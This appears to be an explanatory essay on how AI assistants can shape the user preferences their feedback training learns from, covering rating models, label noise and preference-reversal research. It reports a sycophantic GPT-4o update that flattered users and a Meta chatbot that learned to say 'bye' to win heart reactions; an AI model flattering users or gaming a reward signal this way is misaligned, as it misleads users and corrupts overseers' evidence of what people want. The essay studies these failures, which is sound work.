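# When Assistants Shape the Preferences They Learn From: Endogenous Preferences in User Feedback

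## What user feedback is and how shifting preferences confound it

User feedback consists of the ratings, choices between answers and usage signals that a company collects from people using its deployed AI assistant. Companies use it to train the next version and to decide whether a new version is fit for release. In both cases, they treat the feedback as evidence of what users want.

That reading may be wrong if what users want depends on how the company asks or on the assistant they have been using. Someone who has spent six months with an assistant that praises every draft may rate a blunt answer lower than she would have on her first day. Her rating is sincere, but it reflects those six months as well as the blunt answer, and the company sees only the rating. A preference is *endogenous* when it depends on the process under study, which here means the way of asking or the assistant that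 people are rating, and *exogenous* when it does not. A dislike of coriander is exogenous to a chatbot's training, but a taste for warm, wordy answers may well be endogenous.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one likely contributor, and acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, but counting their ratings can't establish whether they had always liked being agreed with or had become used to it through earlier versions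 of ChatGPT.

### How feedback becomes training

The simplest kind of feedback is a thumbs up or down on an answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates an answer, the company can train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stores the whole conversation related to a rating for up to five years.

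Other feedback comes from paired choices. Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its site for trying out models, two responses to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. Usage signals don't require users to judge responses deliberately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training social chatbots at Meta for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the signals tried was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes inferring engineers' judgments of a coding assistant's answers from their replies. An engineer who rewords the same request, for example, has in effect rejected the last answer.

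Anyone whose judgement of an output becomes training data is a *rater*, whether a user or a paid annotator. The standard route from raters to a finished assistant has three stages, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out in a survey of the field (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
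2. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict from the feedback how highly people will rate an output.
3. They let the assistant write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model's scores can become unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

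Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, applied this process to Meta's chatbot, using real users' reactions. Users can leave a heart on a reply, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers assembled a million examples, chosen so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant on scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with the hearts given a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

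The assistant also became more cheerful, and it started saying goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the version trained without hearts and in 2.8% of replies from the version that gave hearts the highest weight, which sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have received a heart. This is a *confound*, a factor that affects the ratings and that training rewards as if it were quality. This one is easy to catch by counting the word "bye", but a change in the raters themselves is harder to catch because it doesn't produce a telltale word.

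Companies differ in how much they rely on user feedback. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators and judged models of user signals unsuitable for direct optimisation. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select good training examples.

### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about the rater

A paired choice records only which answer won. To turn many wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and sets

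P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, A should be chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on differences in reward. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

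The formula allows for random error, such as a tired rater picking the worse answer. This kind of noise matters most to the first of the views introduced below. But the formula has no term for influences that push choices in one direction, such as the order in which the answers appeared on the screen or the assistant the rater was using last month. It assumes that each answer has a score, given the prompt, and that this score doesn't change while people vote.

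The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that someone who tends to choose A over B and B over C also tends to choose A over C. Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences are sometimes cyclic, because one attribute decides one comparison and a different attribute decides the next. In its usual form, the model also uses the same scores for all raters. If there are several types of rater, paired choices alone cannot reveal what the types are. The model also infers how *much* better an answer is from how *often* it wins, which *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticizes with an example. Nearly everyone will choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the frequencies match, the model treats the two improvements as equally large.

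The assumption that matters here is that the score is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods model a person's preferences with a single static function, even though those preferences change and AI systems can influence them. Lambert says in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from feedback, that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing.

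Bradley-Terry is still a serviceable approximation, and few people who use it believe that human values are literally a number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes. But those preferences are specific to a time and setting. They are the preferences people expressed on the day they voted, on the screen in front of them, after whatever they had been using before.

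### Three routes into the data

Ratings can differ from what people would otherwise prefer in at least three ways, which require different remedies. A restaurant can illustrate all three.

An *elicitation effect* is a change in a rating caused by how someone asked for it. For example, a diner tells the waiter that everything was lovely, then gives the same meal three stars on a form at home. The two occasions differ in their *choice architecture*, which includes the options shown, their order, their wording and the default. Feedback forms for assistants involve many such design choices. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that lets raters call two answers a tie with an eight-point scale that makes them favor one.

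Some of the firmest measurements of this come from recommender systems, the software that suggests films and songs, where researchers met the problem long before chatbots. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review experiments in which people saw a rating that had supposedly been predicted from their own taste, then rated the item themselves. The experimenters had secretly raised or lowered some of the predictions. On a five-star scale, moving the prediction by one star moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars. The effect appeared for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. One study tried seven ways of displaying the prediction, and some reduced the effect but none removed it. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no discernible bias, so the displayed number seems to cause most of the bias.

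An *exposure effect* is a change in a person's preferences caused by the outputs she has already received. For example, a diner who eats every week at a restaurant that salts its food heavily comes to find her own cooking bland. She will say so however she is asked, so better wording of the question cannot remove the effect. Users of an assistant might similarly come to prefer long answers, praise, or a confident recommendation at the end of every answer.

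Elicitation and exposure can be hard to tell apart. In another experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues review, participants had to listen to song samples before naming a price, and they still offered almost 20% more for each extra star in the displayed prediction. The stars may have changed only the price they named. Or people who expected a good song may have enjoyed it more, in which case the prediction changed the experience as well as the report. Adomavicius and colleagues list mechanisms of both kinds.

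A *selection effect* arises because the people who use an assistant and rate it differ from those who do not. If diners who dislike salty food stop coming to a restaurant, the average comment card changes because only the remaining diners fill them in, even though nobody's taste has changed. The hearts at Meta had a similar skew. They clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model trained on them learns much more about what pleases people in those conversations than about what pleases someone fixing a spreadsheet. Something similar happens within a single person's conversations. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it when a concrete answer arrives. A model trained on those thumbs came to favour long answers over questions, even though the question may have made the answer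 good.

### Why more data does not help

A *shaped preference* is one that would have been different with another interface or assistant. It is not necessarily mistaken. A *considered preference* is one the person would keep after getting adequate information, reflecting on it, and learning how the preference arose.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks for comments on her business plan. Answer A flatters the plan, and answer B is candid about its weak points. On reflection she slightly prefers candour, with a considered gap, r_A − r_B, of −0.4. Since σ(−0.4) is about 0.40, she would choose A in about 40% of such comparisons if she followed her considered preference. But she has spent months with an assistant that flatters, which has added 0.8 to the appeal of answers like A. The gap when she chooses is therefore −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4, and she picks A about 60% of the time.

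Suppose the company collects comparisons from many users just like her. With 100 of them, the usual 95% margin of error puts A's share between about 50% and 70%. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%. More votes make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but they can't recover the 40%, because every vote includes the same added 0.8. The votes depend only on the sum of the considered gap and the exposure effect. A considered gap of +0.4 with no exposure effect would produce the same 60%, as would a considered gap of zero with an exposure effect of 0.4.

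Elicitation or selection could also produce the same record. A layout that always puts the flattering answer first might add the 0.8 by itself. Or suppose the preferences of 1,000 users have not changed, with 400 favouring A and 600 favouring B. If 90% of the first group vote and only 40% of the second do, the company receives 360 votes for A and 240 for B, and A again wins 60% of the vote.

Optimisation can greatly amplify the difference between 40% and 60%. The standard training objective subtracts from the reward a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model. Under this objective, the best possible assistant multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose A and B are the only two answers, the starting assistant wrote them equally often, and β is 0.1. A measured gap of +0.4 then gives odds of e^4, or about 55 to 1, so the trained assistant flatters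 98% of the time. If it were trained on the considered gap of −0.4 instead, it would flatter 2% of the time.

The example assumes that the considered gap stayed at −0.4 while the user's choices moved, but often the gap will have changed too, because people learn what they like from experience. A novice programmer may want long explanations in January and three lines of code in June, and the later preference is better informed. The user with the business plan might have found that encouragement gets her to finish plans she would otherwise abandon. If she would stand by that view on reflection, knowing how she came to hold it, then her considered preference has also moved and the 60% is not a distortion. Sometimes feedback changes without any change in preference. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which tries to infer lasting preferences from how users respond over a conversation, acknowledges that a later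 comment may only introduce a new requirement. A shift in the ratings is therefore a reason to ask what caused it and whether the person would endorse the result. Tests that try to separate shaped preferences from considered ones need evidence beyond the votes.

There are four main views of what user feedback measures. The first is that people have stable preferences and feedback is a noisy measurement of them. The second is that people form a preference when they are asked for it. The third is that assistants change what their raters want, and the fourth is that every preference is formed in interaction, so there is no original preference to recover. The views differ on whether using an assistant changes what people want from it, and whether training on the changed feedback makes the change larger. They also differ on whether anyone could detect this in the data, and whether a shaped preference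 can be distinguished from a considered one.

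## The view that feedback is a noisy reading of stable preferences

Most work on training from feedback assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks, and that their ratings measure these preferences with some error. A bathroom scale that reads slightly high one morning and slightly low the next is still useful, because the average of many readings comes close to the person's weight. If user feedback is like this, a company can measure preferences more accurately by collecting more feedback or cleaning it more carefully.

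*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise. Suppose an assistant recommends recipes. Each recipe has a base reward that is the same for everyone. Each person's own tastes add a random amount to that reward, and she picks the recipe with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the share of people who choose recipe A over recipe B follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The formula therefore fits a population with shared, stable preferences and independent individual variation around them.

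The independence can fail even when nobody's preferences change. Xu and colleagues consider short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4, where a large majority of raters prefer the fuller ones. The reward model correctly scores the fuller answers higher when raters see one of each, but it scores the short answers higher when raters see one short answer and three fuller ones. Raters who prefer fuller answers like all three about equally, so they split their votes. If 70% of raters prefer fuller answers, each fuller answer gets about 23% of the votes and the short one gets 30%. The usual format of two answers largely avoids this problem.

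### When the view holds

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name three conditions under which averaging many ratings recovers what people prefer:

- **Clear criteria:** raters share an understanding of what they are judging.
- **Stable attitudes:** they already have a view, and they keep it across time and context.
- **Valid elicitation:** the form or button captures that view without distorting it.

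Ghafouri and colleagues criticize the standard view but grant that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet all three. An engineer who asks for a function that sorts dates, and gets one that works and one that crashes, knows which is better. She would give the same verdict next month on a differently designed form. The case is less clear for the user who wants comments on her business plan, because "better" could mean more encouraging or more useful, and her taste may depend on the assistant she has been using.

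Clear criteria seem to help keep annotators' choices consistent over time, though ordinary users have no instructions to follow. Nie and colleagues collected comparisons from annotators in several batches between September and December 2024, and kept the instructions nearly constant. A reward model trained on all the batches predicted the September choices about as well as one trained only on data up to September (74% against 73%), so the later labels were consistent with the earlier ones.

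### Why random errors do little harm

On reflection, the user with the business plan would choose the flattering answer A over the candid answer B 40% of the time. Suppose that one label in five flips at random, perhaps because people click carelessly. A keeps four fifths of its own votes and gains a fifth of B's:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%.

A still loses. In general, if the true rate is p and each label flips with probability ε, the observed rate is

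½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Random flips move the rate closer to 50% but can't push it past 50% unless more than half the labels flip. In this example, the distance from 50% falls from ten points to six. The company can solve the problem with more data, needing about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect the smaller gap equally clearly. If it knows the error rate, it can also recover the original rate directly: (44% − 20%) / (1 − 0.4) = 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for training and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. At an error rate of 50%, the correction would require dividing by zero, because the labels no longer contain any information.

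Suppose that a fifth of the labels are wrong, as before, but every error turns a vote for B into a vote for A. A's share rises to 60% and the ranking reverses. With the penalty strength used earlier (β = 0.1), an assistant would flatter about 2% of the time if trained on the true 40% share, 8% if trained on the 44% share, and 98% if trained on the 60% share.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some evidence on how often people contradict themselves. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Someone with a fixed preference who misreports it a fifth of the time would agree with herself about this often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Participants were more consistent when they had first called an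 answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%), though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. These figures fit the standard view, but they would also fit people who have no settled preference about some pairs and form one each time someone asks.

Larger studies suggest that errors average out in training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on pairs with one of the three labels picked at random. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training, so using single, noisy labels did not reduce accuracy on this test. But the test could not detect a bias that all three annotators shared, because it counts a unanimous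 mistake as the right answer.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, and the reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 84% to 80%. With half the labels replaced, it was still 76%. They also report that "systematic shift" did little damage, but their shift moved each label one step up or down with equal probability. Because it had no overall direction, the result doesn't apply to raters who all lean the same way.

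Even the rare hearts at Meta are informative in large numbers. Han and colleagues compared their reward model's average scores for ten versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts that each version produced in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. The reward model also gave high scores to saying "bye", so although it predicts very well how often people will press a heart, this doesn't establish that pressing it expresses a preference for the reply.

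### How much corruption a reward model can take

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of label errors in more detail. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in about 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained reward models on the results. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by commercial standards.

Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. The *reward margin* is how much higher that score is on average. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The margin shrank much faster, halving when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Both results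 fit the calculation above, since random flips pull every rate towards 50% but not past it. But a company that watches only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal. This matters because the size of the reward difference affects how strongly training favours the better answer.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the clearest 30% of pairs or the closest 30%. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 40% of test pairs, compared with only 20% after the same number of random flips. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This complicates the standard view, because people are probably more likely to err, or to be swayed by outside influence, when two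 answers are close.

Random errors in the labels can also create a consistent bias in the reward model, such as a greater reliance on an answer's length. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29.

To test how this affects an assistant's answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, a simple substitute for full training. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest among N of them, with N from 1 to 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the pick. Selection with uncorrupted labels raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% selection was effectively no better than picking at random. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, so anyone looking only at those scores would have seen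 steady improvement.

Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the true error rates were higher than the stated ones. The grading model was also trained on the same people's comparisons, so its quality scores would have reflected any bias they shared.

### What richer noise models can absorb

Defenders of the standard view can accept that errors are not uniform and add terms to describe them. The simplest is a quality score for each rater. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise chooses at random, so the analysis can give careless raters less weight.

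Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for differences in how people use a rating scale, since one person's 60 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 80. Raj estimates an offset for each rater's general generosity and a slope for how widely the rater spreads scores. This reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.6% on PRISM, a public dataset, using ratings from about 1,400 people. But Raj proves that the adjustment leaves the ranking of answers unchanged as long as the slopes are positive. For example, subtracting ten points from all of a generous rater's scores doesn't change which answer she likes best. A user who has come to enjoy flattery gives extra credit specifically to flattering answers, which an offset for general generosity can't remove.

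*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each rater a trust value that can be negative. If someone reliably picks the worse option, the method reverses her choices and learns from them. But reversing the reward function and every trust value together leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data alone can't show which raters are right. In effect, the method assumes the majority is right. In simulations with ten raters, it recovered the correct ranking about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and it failed when reversed raters were in the majority. If most users had come to prefer flattery, a method like this could treat the few who had not as unreliable.

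Other models let the chance of an error depend on the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates this chance from features such as length, since long answers are harder to judge. Such corrections can fail when errors cluster around a feature unrelated to the true preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated errors of this kind in 40% of the labels, and no method tested could recover what the simulated raters preferred.

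The amount of noise to remove is also hard to estimate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the comparisons in the Anthropic dataset as probably noisy, about three times Wu's estimate for the same dataset. How much of the data counts as noise therefore seems to depend heavily on what an analyst takes the true preference to be.

A noise model can account for a shift in ratings only if it can compare the shifted ratings with unshifted ones. If some users have spent months with a flattering assistant and others have not, a suitable term could estimate the difference between them. If all users have, the shift is part of the average, which these models treat as the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues add that different failures need different remedies. A rating from someone with no opinion should be discarded or given less weight, but a rating that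 depends on the wording calls for a better question. Adding parameters to a single noise model would make these cases harder to distinguish.

### Whether verifiable rewards make ratings matter less

Another defence is that human ratings are becoming less important. A *verifiable reward* comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. The check doesn't depend on any user's taste, so months of using a flattering assistant can't distort it.

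Verifiable rewards cover a large and valuable part of what assistants do, but a program can't check whether comments on a business plan were too kind. Nie and colleagues also distinguish tasks with objective answers from social conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation too. Even if an assistant is trained entirely on verifiable rewards, its maker may rely on ratings when deciding whether to release it. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted heart reactions, alongside other checks, to make that decision.

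Rubrics extend automatic scoring to tasks without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to each answer. Because verdicts can vary between runs, *RAR^2* (2026) has the judge repeat its evaluation several times and keeps the criteria that consistently distinguish answers. This addresses random variation in the judge, but not a consistent bias, such as always favouring warm answers.

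Someone also has to decide what belongs in the rubric. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that judged answers without a rubric predicted users' choices 59.6% of the time. A rubric with criteria and weights learned from other users' choices raised this to 72.8%. Because the improvement came from user feedback, any shift in preferences that those users shared could also end up in the rubric.

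## The view that people form the preference when they are asked

A view from psychology holds that on many questions people have no preference until someone asks, and that they form one in order to answer. The standard view instead treats a rating as a measurement of a preference the person already had. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates the difference with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat another comparison, in which people design their preferences like architects rather than dig them up like archaeologists.

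Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. The user who wants comments on her business plan cares about both encouragement and finding the plan's weak points, but she may have no fixed way of weighing them. If a company asks which answer was more motivating, she thinks of encouragement and picks the flattering one, but if it asks which was more useful, she picks the candid one. A company that always asks the same question will get a stable result, and more votes will make it look more certain. To find out whether the preference itself is stable, someone has to ask the same people in more than one way.

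### Answers from people who have no opinion

In the extreme case, people answer without having any view. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the answers matched so poorly that many looked random. Converse concluded that many people had no stable attitude to report. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. Well-informed people also give them on questions they haven't considered before. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

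A *constructed preference* contains some information, because the person has real considerations to draw on. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If someone picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be reasonable.

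When people have no opinion about two answers (a "non-attitude") and choose at random, their errors mostly average out in training. But if many of them pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, their choices create a bias that averaging doesn't remove.

### A preference reversal, step by step

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. If people have a fixed ranking of two bets, they should reveal the same ranking whether they choose between the bets or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, predicted that people would often choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. One of their pairs was:

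- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 per play, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. A reversal happens like this:

1. A student sees both bets and picks the one he would rather play. The odds stand out, so he picks the safe bet.
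2. About an hour later, he sees each bet on its own. The experimenter tells him that he owns a ticket to play it and asks for the lowest price at which he would sell.
3. For the safe bet, he starts from the $4 prize. He is almost certain to win it, so he comes down only a little, perhaps to $3.90.
4. For the long shot, he starts from $16 and comes down to allow for the poor odds. He doesn't come down far enough, and stops at perhaps $7.
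5. His prices now put the long shot first, although he chose the safe bet.

The prices in this example are made up, but Lichtenstein and Slovic propose the same process. People who are asked for a price start from the money they could win, whereas people who are asked to choose have no such starting point. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students asked on average $3.56 more than the long shots were worth and 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth.

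Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Across all students and pairs, 42.5% of responses showed this reversal and only 3.1% showed the opposite one. This difference is hard to explain as random error, because the two kinds of reversal would be equally common if students had a fixed ranking and made errors equally often in both tasks.

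The students also rated how strongly they preferred each choice, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average was 2.94, and it was just as high when students later reversed as when they were consistent. These ratings count against one possible defense of fixed preferences, that the students really preferred the long shots and were close to guessing when they chose.

The bets in that experiment were imaginary. In another, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final decision. The predicted reversal still made up 32% of responses, against 5% for the opposite one. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. For one pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the other. The economists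 David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted under their controls.

Slovic reviews later experiments that support the idea that preferences reverse because different questions draw attention to different things. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass instead of money. Asking for a price in dollars seems to draw more attention to the prize when the prize is also in dollars.

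Two teams of economists eliminated reversals in experimental markets where people repeated their decisions, got feedback and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. These conditions may have made people consult a preference they already had, or taught them to follow a rule. Either way, they are very different from the conditions in which a user clicks a feedback button, because a user who contradicts herself there loses nothing and never finds out.

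Assistants' makers ask for preferences in ways comparable to those used in experiments on gambles. Users may judge one answer on its own with a thumbs-up, or choose between two answers shown side by side. Some qualities may be easier to notice in a comparison. For example, a user might not realise that an answer has left something out until she sees another that includes it, whereas she can recognise a friendly tone immediately. The same users might then give more thumbs-up to friendly answers but choose thorough ones in pairs. This is an extrapolation from the experiments on gambles, which can't establish how large the effect would be for a chatbot's answers.

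### How consistently people rate chatbots

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in ratings of chatbots. They sort responses into four types, which they illustrate with people in the PRISM dataset who scored an identical answer more than once, on a scale up to 100:

- **Non-attitude:** the person has no real preference. Someone scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", written in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard such ratings or give them less weight.
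- **Constructed preference:** the person judges by whatever stands out at the time. Someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The remedy is a better question, and caution in interpreting the answer.
- **Measurement artifact:** the procedure failed. A chatbot merely repeated the user's question back, and the same person scored this at 47 and at 1, probably giving the 47 without reading the answer properly. The remedy is to fix the form or screen the raters.
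- **Genuine preference:** the person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled. Someone scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and at 85. Developers can train on ratings like these.

To tell these types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a person gives consistent answers:

- **Over time:** does she rate the same item similarly on another day?
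- **Across wordings:** does she rate two versions with the same meaning similarly?
- **Across orders:** does she choose the same answer when the two swap places?
- **Across related items:** do her ratings on one theme add up to a coherent position?

Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, while answers that change with the question's wording suggest a constructed preference. The simplest version of these checks, which repeats 5–8% of each person's items, would add about 5–10% to the cost of collecting the data. None of the checks detects people who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways, or a stable preference that an assistant has shaped.

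Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency over time in PRISM and across wordings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot on a scale of 0 to 100. They paired similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

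These percentages are difficult to interpret. The chatbot's answer was the same both times in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as similar, since a much wider pool of PRISM pairs gave about 55%. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and 392 of them involve requests that differ in meaning, so a gap between the scores may be justified. The other 281 involve requests with the same meaning and are more informative. The scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of these, and by more than 30 in 17%.

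Two of the PluriHarms pairs show when such inconsistency matters. One pair is two wordings of a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost identical (48 and 49) because the differences cancelled out. The other pair is two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24% of people scored the versions more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. A reward model would therefore learn about the same thing from either wording of the app question, but different things from the two wordings of the reactor request. However, a single researcher decided which requests had the same meaning, and some raters may have seen a real difference in intent between the two reactor requests.

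Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the PRISM cases in which the same person had scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. There were only 44 such cases, of which they judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common each type is among ratings in general. The classification also relied on judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this result follows partly from their criteria, one of which was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

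Inconsistency would matter more if inconsistent people also tended to score requests higher or lower than others, and in PluriHarms they seem to score them lower. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine these two counts, and keeping only the consistent raters would change about 11%.

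Even the smaller figure doesn't establish that the consistent raters are more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of requests. This measure would count a rater as inconsistent for carefully separating mild privacy requests from serious ones, and as perfectly consistent for scoring them all at 100. This could also help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering produces a better reward model is an open question.

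### Choice blindness and what people know about their choices

If people construct preferences as they answer, they may not know afterwards why they answered as they did. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues published an experiment in which people chose between two faces. The experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other and asked people to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*.

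Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people rate a chatbot's answers. Fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked what made it better. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had chosen it. Participants did not report the swap in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%). One person had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called it the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised that detail as specific and accurate.

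The figure of 91% probably overstates how many people were unaware. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have taken it for a technical fault or not wanted to make a fuss. The explanations also suggest that people remembered something of what they had chosen:

| What the explanation drew on | Trials (of 200) |
|---|---|
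| The answer the person had actually chosen | 69 |
| The swapped answer on the screen | 42 |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response" | 71 |
| The person reported the swap | 18 |

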